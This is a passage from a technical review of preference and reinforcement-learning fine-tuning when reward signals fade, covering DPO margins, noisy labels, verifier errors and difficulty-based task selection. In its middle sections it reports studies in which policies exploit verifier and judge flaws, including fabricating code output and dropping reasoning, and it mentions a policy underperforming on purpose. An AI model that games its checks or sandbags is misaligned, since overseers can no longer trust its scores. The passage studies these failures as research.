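Fixing one kind of stall can therefore cause the other. Pairing excellent answers with terrible ones makes D large, but the policy soon separates them and the weight fades. Closer pairs keep their weight, but their directions nearly cancel, which makes D small. Making the current policy the new reference resets every margin to 0 and every weight to 0.5. However, fresh answers from an improved policy are likely to resemble each other more, which would shrink D.

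Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, choose pairs using both the reward model's gap and the policy's margin. The two are equal at DPO's optimum, so they rank pairs by the absolute reward gap minus the absolute value of the policy's current margin. The reward model separates high-ranking pairs clearly, but the policy does not. Because DPO's margins all start at 0, they take the policy's margins from SimPO, a variant that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference policy.

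Training on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, instead of a random 40% raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 for Gemma-2-9b-it. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. The selection rule also beat selecting by either of its two quantities alone.

### When similar answers push probability elsewhere

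Similar answers can do worse than slow DPO down. For a small gradient step on one pair, the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer is proportional to:

‖s(w)‖² − s(w)·s(l)

If the second term is larger, the chosen answer becomes less probable. The margin still grows because the rejected answer's probability falls even more. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. With a cosine similarity of 0.99, this happens once the rejected answer's score function is about 1% longer than the chosen one's.

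Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this with one-word answers in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so the difference between their internal representations contains little of that shared meaning and may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

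The same effect made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse fewer unsafe requests. When the team trained it to prefer some refusals of such requests to other answers, its refusal rate on a benchmark of unsafe requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then scored each pair of answers by the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's representation. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding a supervised term to the loss.

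*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a more reassuring result for one-word answers, that DPO raises the probability of the chosen word and lowers that of the rejected one. But the proof assumes that training adjusts only the final layer and leaves the model's internal representations fixed. Training normally changes both, and in the experiments by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, the chosen word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

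### How reliable comparisons are when answers are close

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, they become less reliable as the answers get closer in quality. If a rater picks the better answer with probability p, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over many labels, the weight in the DPO update becomes p − σ(m), which is p − 0.5 at the start of training.

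| Reward gap | Rater picks the better answer | Two raters agree | Average starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 0.025 |

Every label starts with a weight of 0.5, however close the two answers are. When they are close, most of a label's effect is noise that cancels out over many labels. Telling which answer is better with the same confidence takes roughly 550 times as many labels at a gap of 0.1 as at a gap of 2.

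Early reports on repeated rounds of RLHF are consistent with this loss of contrast. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators how much better the preferred answer was. Its helpfulness reward model matched the annotators on about 81% of pairs when they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only about 55% when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. The share of pairs in that last category grew as Meta collected comparisons from better versions of the model.

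The public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested in 2025 correctly ranked 80% to 86% of pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, but only 64% to 76% of pairs sampled from the policies in training. One reason is probably that the two answers in an on-policy pair are more alike, since they come from the same model, while UltraFeedback contains answers from many models. The policies' text may also have differed from the reward models' training data. The correct order came from ArmoRM, another reward model, so these figures measure agreement between models rather than agreement with people.

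A mislabeled pair can also look especially valuable. Huang and colleagues describe a pair in which the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. A rule that kept the signs of these two margins would score the pair 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Their rule ignores the signs and scores it 0.7, which is below average. When GPT-4 rechecked the top 10% of pairs under each rule, it agreed with the labels more often for the rule without signs. However, this rule also skips pairs where the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right.

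### Fresh data, retrained reward models and finer scores

The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them. Anthropic did this roughly every week in 2022. When the datasets were the same size, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the newer data.

In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, retraining the reward model only on pairs from the policy doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's own outputs from 58.7% to 66.0%. It also lowered accuracy on dataset outputs from 76.2% to 63.0%. A mixture with 75% of pairs from the policy kept nearly all of the gain, reaching 65.6% on the policy's outputs, with a much smaller drop on dataset outputs, to 73.2%. The retrained reward models still ranked about a third of the policy's pairs wrongly, although their training labels matched the ground truth exactly.

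New prompts help some preference-training methods more than others. Huang and colleagues had each policy rewrite existing prompts and answer the new ones, then used ArmoRM to choose the better answers. They compared training on 10,000 pairs selected this way with training on 10,000 pairs from additional existing prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO scored 34.6% on Arena-Hard with the rewritten prompts and 28.5% with the existing ones. With DPO, it scored 35.4% and 35.0%. For Gemma-2-9b-it, the rewritten prompts raised the score by 7.4 points under SimPO and 0.2 points under DPO.

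Finer scoring rubrics can separate answers that a coarse score would treat as equal, but partial credit can also create the mediocre plateau that Shang and colleagues describe. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, the half-points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked, so a finer rubric needs testing on the policy that will train with it.

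### One model as writer and judge

Fresh comparisons are expensive if people make them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy judge its own answers. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on a few thousand human-written examples of following instructions, plus a smaller set of examples of grading answers. A fine-tuned model generated the grading examples, and the team kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

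1. The model writes four answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
2. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and the procedure drops the prompt if the scores tie.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the result becomes both writer and judge for the next round.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round of DPO and to 20.4% after the second. Its judging improved less, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. This joint improvement was the method's main attraction, because in ordinary RLHF the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

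The average answer also more than doubled in length over the same rounds. Automated judges often favour long answers, so part of the higher win rate may be due to length. Two rounds of DPO are too few to show whether the gains last.

The loop can still lose its contrast when grades tie, answers are nearly identical, or the judge cannot tell good answers apart. Later work measured the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrinking over rounds of such training, and widened it again by taking the rejected answers from an earlier checkpoint.

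*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) removes the written grading step and ranks the model's outputs by DPO's implicit reward instead. If the margin is measured against the same reference, every pair labelled this way starts with a positive margin, so its weight is below 0.5 and its label agrees with the model's existing ranking.

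## What steers training once the intended signal is weak

Training seldom stops when the reward signal weakens. The loss usually includes terms other than the reward, and the reward itself contains errors, so these make up more of each update as the useful part shrinks. The Adam optimizer can then scale the smaller update back up, and Muon, a newer optimizer, gives every update to a weight matrix roughly the same size. As a result, a batch that yields mostly noise moves the parameters about as far as an informative one.

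### The pull of the reference policy

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy applies to every rollout, so it pushes the policy back towards the reference even when a group of rollouts gives no reward signal.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers drew 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, and selected 190 problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved either every time or never. When they trained the model on these problems with GRPO, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. Training on such problems alone does little harm, because the penalty has no effect on a policy that still equals the reference. In a mixed batch, however, the penalty on these problems works against whatever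 the policy learns from the others.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate where reward and penalty balance. They treat each problem as a choice between good and bad solutions and follow the average update. With a perfect verifier, the policy settles where:

log-odds of failure under the reference − log-odds of failure under the policy = κ × √(f(1 − f))

Here f is the policy's failure rate, and κ is the strength of the reward updates relative to the penalty. As f approaches zero, the push from the reward on the right side also goes to zero, while the pull of the penalty on the left keeps growing. If the reference policy fails half the time, the policy settles at a failure rate of about 3% when κ is 20 and 0.11% when κ is 200, and further training does not lower either figure.

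Some developers leave the penalty out. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did so for an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model from the company Zyphra, described in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*. In early tests they had combined a penalty with rollouts from slightly outdated copies of the policy, and the answers kept getting longer without earning more reward. They suspect the cause was the penalty's formula, which summed, over the tokens in an answer, the log of the ratio between the current policy's probability and the older copy's. This log ratio is negative on average for tokens sampled from the older copy, so subtracting the sum gave answers a bonus that tended to grow with their length.

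The same team deliberately rewarded short correct answers, with a bonus that grows with the success rate. Suppose fifteen of sixteen rollouts are correct. Under the team's formula, being correct adds about 1.07 units of advantage, and being the shortest correct answer instead of the longest adds as much as 1. But only one rollout is an example of a wrong answer, while all fifteen correct ones carry information about length. On problems the policy has nearly mastered, much of the training therefore teaches brevity.

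### Verifier errors near saturation

Washbourne and colleagues found that a coarse verifier is good enough while a model is weak. Near saturation, small verifier errors, incomplete code tests or odd patterns in the answer key can dominate what remains of the gradient, and learning often levels off. The team could usually trace a plateau to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were practically impossible within the rollout budget, or flaws that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. They report no controlled experiment on this, but simple arithmetic points the same way. Suppose a verifier gets 1% of its verdicts wrong at random and the policy makes 10,000 attempts:

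| Success rate | Wrong attempts rejected | Correct attempts rejected | Share of rejections that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 90% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Real checkers are often worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers on a maths benchmark but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. When a policy answers 90% of problems correctly, nearly half of that checker's rejections are already mistaken. The errors may also be concentrated on hard problems, where the policy can still improve. A verifier without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

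If a verifier's errors are random, the average update still points the right way as long as the verdicts are better than chance. Rad and colleagues show that the update's direction depends on J, which is 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate, and is 0 for a verifier that tosses a coin. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code and flipped some of the verdicts. Over two passes through the data, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with correct verdicts, to 18.6% with J at 0.7 and to 13.4% with J at 0. When J was −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

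Random errors matter more towards the end of training. In Rad and colleagues' model, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the failure rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time. With any steady rate of false rejections, it falls only in inverse proportion to time, so cutting it a hundredfold takes 100 times as long rather than 10 times as long. False rejections also raise the failure rate at which the training signal and the reference penalty balance. In the example with κ at 200, rejecting 1% of correct answers roughly triples it, from 0.11% to 0.33%. The coding runs could not test these predictions because their accuracy never got near saturation.

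Even with a perfect verifier, each update depends partly on which rollouts the policy happens to produce. When failures become a hundred times rarer, the expected update shrinks about a hundredfold, but its random variation shrinks only about tenfold.

Training can raise test scores even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Clipping in the training algorithm may have amplified habits the Qwen model already had, or its earlier training data may have included the test problems. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward is informative.

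### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

When a verifier's errors are random, its false acceptances hardly matter near saturation. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the verifier has a 1% error rate, 10,000 attempts include 100 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts only one of those on average.

Suppose the verifier always misses one kind of mistake and makes no other errors. Early in training, 5,000 of 10,000 attempts are wrong, and 100 of those contain the mistake. The verifier therefore wrongly accepts 1% of all attempts, or 2% of the wrong ones. Training then removes the 4,900 failures that the verifier catches. If the policy keeps making the missed mistake at the same rate, its success rate is now 99%. The verifier still wrongly accepts 1% of all attempts, but these are now the only failures. Every attempt earns the same reward, so the reward gives no signal for correcting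 them. The verifier's flaw would be harmless if the policy never made that kind of mistake.

The mistake may not spread. In a tabular policy, correct answers and accepted mistakes get the same advantage, and whichever is more common gains faster, so at a success rate of 99% the mistake would stay rare. It is more dangerous on problems where correct answers are still uncommon, or where another term, such as a bonus for brevity, favours it.

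In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a verifier for decimal arithmetic. With a correct verifier, their two models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement, as did rejecting correct answers in a common format. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned a reward, and training stalled.

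In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "certainly", which fits easily in front of correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. With a correct verifier on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

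A model can learn a shortcut from a single problem. In one run, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* trained a model on one geometry problem whose verifier rewarded a correct answer without any reasoning. Within 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

Biases in language-model judges work in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Another judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into one such phrase.

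Researchers use the term over-optimization when the measured reward keeps rising while true performance levels off or falls. One study in the survey used a weak judge to grade medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. A fading signal would produce this result, because once a policy has made the easy improvements, more of its remaining gains come from the judge's mistakes. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

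### When the comparisons are unreliable

A strong reference penalty limits the damage from bad labels, but it also limits what the policy can learn from good ones. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied this trade-off in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* by having small models supervise larger ones. The small models wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and made the comparisons for DPO. The tasks were maths problems, database queries and following instructions safely.

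Fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations still made the larger models better than their small supervisors. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. On the maths problems, DPO helped when the comparisons were always correct. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the policy over-optimize the errors in the labels, while a strong penalty kept it too close to the fine-tuned model to unlearn the mistakes it had copied from the demonstrations.

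Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the training data. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations where the supervisor prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the dataset and giving priority to the most confident choices.
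5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model from scratch on the edited data.

A wrong comparison then produces one bad demonstration, which a later round can replace. Because each model starts afresh, it can differ a lot from the previous one without building on that model's errors. The method beat DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks. Replacing demonstrations without consulting the supervisor made performance worse, so even the unreliable comparisons carried useful information.

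Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people working under time pressure. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and at most a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. But participants chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, either because those answers were no longer clearly better or because they were harder to judge. Label refinement can therefore lose contrast too. The study also leaves open whether reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would fail as DPO did, and whether hurried people make the same errors as people facing tasks beyond their ability.

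### Rare failures in safety training

Safety training gets less signal as a policy's behavior improves. At a failure rate of 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups of eight sampled responses contain a failure, yet ten million uses of the model would still produce about 10,000 failures.

When failures are rare, errors in the safety reward have more influence on training. If 0.1% of answers are real failures and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, it flags about ten acceptable answers for every real failure. If these false alarms cluster on medical questions, for example, the policy could learn to refuse those questions. The reference penalty may also push the policy back toward failures if the reference is a copy of the model from before safety training that failed more often.

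Developers can have people or other models search for prompts on which the policy is more likely to misbehave, sample many answers to each, and add the prompts that produce failures to the training set. This helps most when failures are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, for an average failure rate of 0.1%. Training only on the prompts that produce failures raises the share of answer groups containing both successes and failures from 0.6% to 57%. If the policy instead fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, choosing among those prompts doesn't help. Developers then need far more samples, or new prompts that make the failure more likely.

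Fixing the failures that one search finds does not rule out others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for meaningless outputs that a judge would accept, then trained the judge to reject them. This training prevented all eight training collapses that the original judge had caused, but a new search still found outputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Searching for a policy's failures has the same limitation, and it finds only failures that someone or something can recognise. The failure rate on the prompts it collects also does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

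A policy that underperforms on purpose also makes its rewards more uniform, because deliberate failures get the same low score as failures from lack of ability.

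## Choosing and ordering tasks by difficulty

When most of a problem set no longer produces comparisons, a developer can change which problems the policy attempts without changing the loss. Even a policy that solves most problems every time has a frontier of tasks it solves only sometimes. Selection methods differ in how they find these tasks and how many rollouts they use to do so.

### Discarding silent groups and refilling the batch

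Dynamic sampling, the method from *DAPO*, finds the frontier by trying everything and throwing away what turns out to be useless. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 rollouts on each from the current policy.
2. Score the rollouts with the verifier.
3. Discard every group that is all correct or all wrong, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds less than a full batch, draw more prompts and repeat.
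5. Compute the advantages and update the policy on the full buffer.

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems and tested it on AIME 2024, an American school competition. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. Several other changes raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. That was the largest gain from any single change, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems.

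Keeping the silent groups, whose rollouts all earn the same reward, would not change the sum of the reward-driven gradients, only the size of the step. Dynamic sampling is therefore like enlarging the batch until it contains enough informative prompts. This makes the update steadier and saves the computation of training on silent groups, but it extracts no more information from the same rollouts than ordinary GRPO would.

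The amount of extra sampling rises as the policy improves. If every problem had a success rate of 95%, the trainer would sample about three groups of eight for each one it kept, and at 99% it would sample about thirteen. *DAPO* found that overall training time hardly changed, partly because the policy needed fewer steps. It also argues that extra rollouts add little delay when a system has to wait for its longest ones anyway.

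*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger overhead for dynamic sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, dynamic sampling used 1.26 million rollouts and took 10.4 hours, compared with 573,000 rollouts and 6.8 hours for uniform sampling. The average score on six maths benchmarks was 38.0 with dynamic sampling and 37.0 with uniform sampling. For the 7B model, dynamic sampling used twice as many rollouts, took 36% longer and scored 0.4 points higher.

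*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for concentrating training on problems of middling difficulty, since it usually discards the hardest and the nearly solved ones. Ordinary GRPO has the same bias, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards contribute nothing to it either. The bias comes from giving every prompt the same number of rollouts, and *Reinforce-Ada* avoids it by adapting the number to the prompt.

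### Ranking problems by their variance

A group with one success in eight attempts and a group with four both pass the filter, but the second gives a larger update. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) ranks problems by the reward variance, p(1 − p), which it calls learnability. At each step, the trainer draws four times as many problems as it needs, attempts each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest estimated variance.

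The justification combines two inequalities. A small step along the gradient, with learning rate β, raises the expected reward V by about β‖∇V‖². The variance bound limits ‖∇V‖², which gives:

improvement ≤ β × E[‖s(y)‖²] × p(1 − p)

The published theorem works token by token and assumes that the advantages at different tokens are uncorrelated with the overlap between their score functions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes p(1 − p) from the bound, so the argument does not apply directly.

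In their NeurIPS abstract, Foster and colleagues state that the method provably maximizes the expected improvement. But the theorem only sets an upper limit, and they acknowledge in the paper that a question about the result of a coin toss would rank highly.

The experiments used two small models: Rho-Math-1B for PPO and VinePPO, and Qwen2.5-1.5B for GRPO. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates the expected reward with extra rollouts from partly finished answers.

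| Algorithm and training set | Test accuracy, uniform | Test accuracy, LILO | Reduction in steps to match uniform's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column counts training steps, but each step takes longer with LILO because it needs more sampling. In the PPO runs, sampling took 20 of the 220 seconds per step, so quadrupling it raised the total to 280 seconds. Reducing the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 therefore makes training about twice as fast. If sampling took nearly all of the time, as it can with long reasoning, quadrupling the rollouts would make training slower overall, even with 1.5 times fewer steps. For VinePPO, which already samples hundreds of rollouts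 per problem, selection added only 50 seconds to a step of 2,000.

### Predicting which problems will be useful

LEEPS, a method from Liang, Zhou and colleagues, avoids the extra rollouts by predicting which problems will give mixed results. It divides the candidates into two pools. The exploit pool contains problems whose latest group had both successes and failures, and the sampler picks each one with probability proportional to p(1 − p). The explore pool contains problems that the policy has not yet tried, or whose latest group had only successes or only failures.

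LEEPS estimates the success rate of each problem in the explore pool from similar problems. To find these, it records the model's internal activations at the end of each prompt before training and looks for the prompts with the closest activations. The estimate is a weighted average of the latest success rates on these problems. The sampler gives priority to problems with an estimate near one half, and lowers the priority of problems it has already tried often.

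The sampler also adjusts each pool's share of the batch so that about 90% of groups have mixed results. If exploit problems recently gave mixed results 95% of the time and explore problems 50% of the time, about 11% of the batch would come from the explore pool.

LEEPS scored 39.2 with the 1.5B model and 47.5 with the 7B model, compared with 37.0 and 45.2 for uniform sampling with the same number of rollouts and the same training time. It beat the best rival method by 1.0 and 1.7 points, respectively. Replacing the neighbour estimates with random exploration lowered the scores to 37.5 and 45.9, so most of the gain over uniform sampling depended on those estimates. These scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best that a version reached within a chosen stretch of training.

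### How a mixture of difficulties can order itself

A curriculum is a rule for choosing or ordering tasks by difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, a model trained on a random mixture of difficulties learns easier tasks before harder ones even without a curriculum.

The task gives the policy a starting state and L instructions, each of which changes the state. The policy must apply them in order and receives a reward of 1 only if the final state is correct. The policy is a one-layer transformer that can already apply a single instruction. Training only has to teach its attention, which selects relevant input, to find the right instruction at each step.

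Let Δ be the probability of a correct step minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. The success rate on a task of length L is then about Δ^L, and the gradient from that task satisfies:

gradient ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny for long tasks that the policy cannot yet do, and the second is tiny for tasks it has mastered. Longer tasks also have a lower Δ because there are more instructions to choose from. A long task alone gives almost no signal at the start, but shorter tasks train the same attention parameters. If the next task is only moderately longer, the policy starts to succeed at it while the shorter task still gives a strong gradient. If the next task is much longer, the policy almost masters the shorter task before it starts to succeed at the longer one, so further progress depends on the shorter task's shrinking gradient.

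The theorems assume a uniform mixture of lengths, each about R times the previous one. Let d be the number of states, M the longest length and η the step size. C is a constant set by how sharply the pretrained part of the model distinguishes right from wrong steps, and it is also the shortest length in the mixture. The wait is the number of updates between 99% success at one length and 1% success at the next. Up to logarithmic factors, it is:

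- (M/η) × d^(C − 1) if R grows with d, up to M/(2C)
- at most (M/η) × d^(C − 1 − C²/(C + R)) if R is a constant of at least 2

For example, if C and R are both 4, the first wait grows as d³, while the second grows no faster than d, apart from the factor M/η. In both cases, success then rises from 1% to 99% within about (M/η) × L updates, where L is the new length. After a large jump, success therefore stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly.

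Several conditions limit the result:

- The instructions form a finite, non-abelian simple group, so their order matters, and exactly one instruction leads from any state to any other.
- Wrong sequences of instructions almost never reach the right final state by accident.
- M grows as a power of d, with an exponent between 0.1 and 1.
- The pretrained part of the model stays fixed, and attention starts out uniform.
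- Training follows the exact average gradient in small steps, scaled by task length.

The theorems describe what happens as d becomes very large and leave out the final jump to length M. They don't show whether a particular jump, such as from 5 steps to 35, counts as large.

In experiments on a small transformer with 96 states, progress passed from one length to the next when the training mixture contained tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps. With only 5 and 35 steps, reward on the longer task stayed near zero. The team also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply whole numbers. When the training data contained only five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. With a mixture of three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy at the hardest level stayed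 at zero. These runs confirm the plateau more clearly than the sudden success after it, because the hardest tasks never succeeded when the gaps were large.

In this theory, hard tasks differ from easy ones only in length. Hard real problems may also need rare knowledge or a different kind of reasoning, which practice on easier problems might not teach. Still, the theory gives a reason not to remove nearly solved tasks too early, since their weak gradients may be all that moves the policy towards the next level of difficulty.

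### Comparisons with uniform sampling

An explicit schedule may add little if a random mixture already produces its own order. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, defining difficulty by the number of reasoning steps, facts or characters. They compared random sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each.

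In one study, no schedule gave a consistent advantage, either in reinforcement learning or in supervised training. For example, after Llama-3.2-1B was trained on problems with one to five steps, its accuracy on problems with eleven or more steps rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with an easy-to-hard schedule. However, the model already solved 39% of the five-step problems before training, so it could learn from the hardest training problems without starting on easier ones. The study compared final accuracy, so a schedule might still speed up early learning.

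*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of selection methods, with 12 random seeds for each method on Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO with uniform sampling raised the average score on 12 maths, logic and science benchmarks by 7.76 points. None of eight methods for selecting or reweighting rollouts reliably improved on that. One of them, which kept only groups with two or three correct answers out of five, scored 0.08 points higher than uniform sampling (95% confidence interval −0.67 to 0.82). Three methods that adjusted the mixture of subjects during training did not reliably beat a fixed mixture either.

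The *DataFlex-RL* filters removed rollouts without replacing them, which shrank the batch. Dynamic sampling and LILO sample more problems to fill the batch, so these results do not test either method directly. *DataFlex-RL* also cautions that its results do not prove the methods it compared are equivalent, and longer training might reveal a difference between them.

The experiment shows how easily a small study can rank the wrong method first. One method led after three seeds but fell below uniform sampling after twelve. The reported confidence interval implies that two uniform sampling runs differing only in their seed would score nearly a point apart on average. LEEPS leads its best rival by not much more than that, although on different benchmarks. Rankings also depend on the choice of benchmarks. For nine versions of another Qwen model, the ranking on six mostly mathematical tests had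 a correlation of −0.33 with the ranking on all twelve.

### Which problems training improves

Selection by success rate may also add little because success rates are a poor guide to what training will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen training runs, eight starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were public models from different research groups. The main analysis covered competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in at most about 10% of attempts, and measured how much each run raised the success rate on each problem.

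Runs from the same base model largely agreed on which problems improved. Duan split the runs into two halves, measured how well their average gains matched, and used the result to estimate the highest correlation any prediction could reach, which was about 0.9 for both base models. The correlation between the two base models' gains was only 0.25, so whether training fixes a problem depends on the model as well as the problem.

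Signals available before training explained little of this pattern. The base model's success rate correlated with the gains at 0.19 for the first base model and 0.29 for the second. A larger model's success rate correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.45, but even the best signals explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation.

The gains of one existing checkpoint predicted the gains of a single new run better than all the advance signals combined. The correlation was 0.52 versus 0.33 for the first base model, and 0.34 versus 0.17 for the second. Part of this lead arises because both runs' gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's success rate. With separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlation was 0.37 for the first model and 0.28 for the second, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for the best single advance signal.

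A checkpoint helps only if someone has already trained the same base model. Duan also predicted gains on test problems rather than choosing training problems, so we don't yet know whether selecting tasks this way would improve a new run. The weak result for success rates still shows that p(1 − p) predicts whether a group will produce an update, but not how much the policy will gain from it.

### Outdated estimates, forgotten tasks and empty pools

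A problem's difficulty label depends on the policy attempting it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not always solve and tested gpt-oss-120b on them. Changing the model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different category (never, sometimes or always solved), although fresh rollouts from the same model would also have moved some of them. A tighter limit on response length also made the problems look harder, because it cut off unfinished answers.

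Difficulty labels also go out of date as a policy learns. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) found that estimates made once before training soon became inaccurate. Testing the current policy before every step gave the best estimates but added about 45 to 48 hours.

Inaccurate labels may do less damage than this suggests. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two similar rules for removing problems by difficulty. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%, but over five seeds each, the resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy, too little for the experiment to measure reliably.

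Dropping solved tasks is also risky because later training may make the policy worse at them. Its rollouts on those tasks would then have mixed results again and could correct the decline, but only if the trainer still samples them. LEEPS keeps solved problems in its explore pool, so they can return. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that the order of a curriculum changed which difficulty levels a model retained but did not widen the overall range it could handle. It attributes the gains on hard tasks after easy-to-hard training to the model having practised them most recently.

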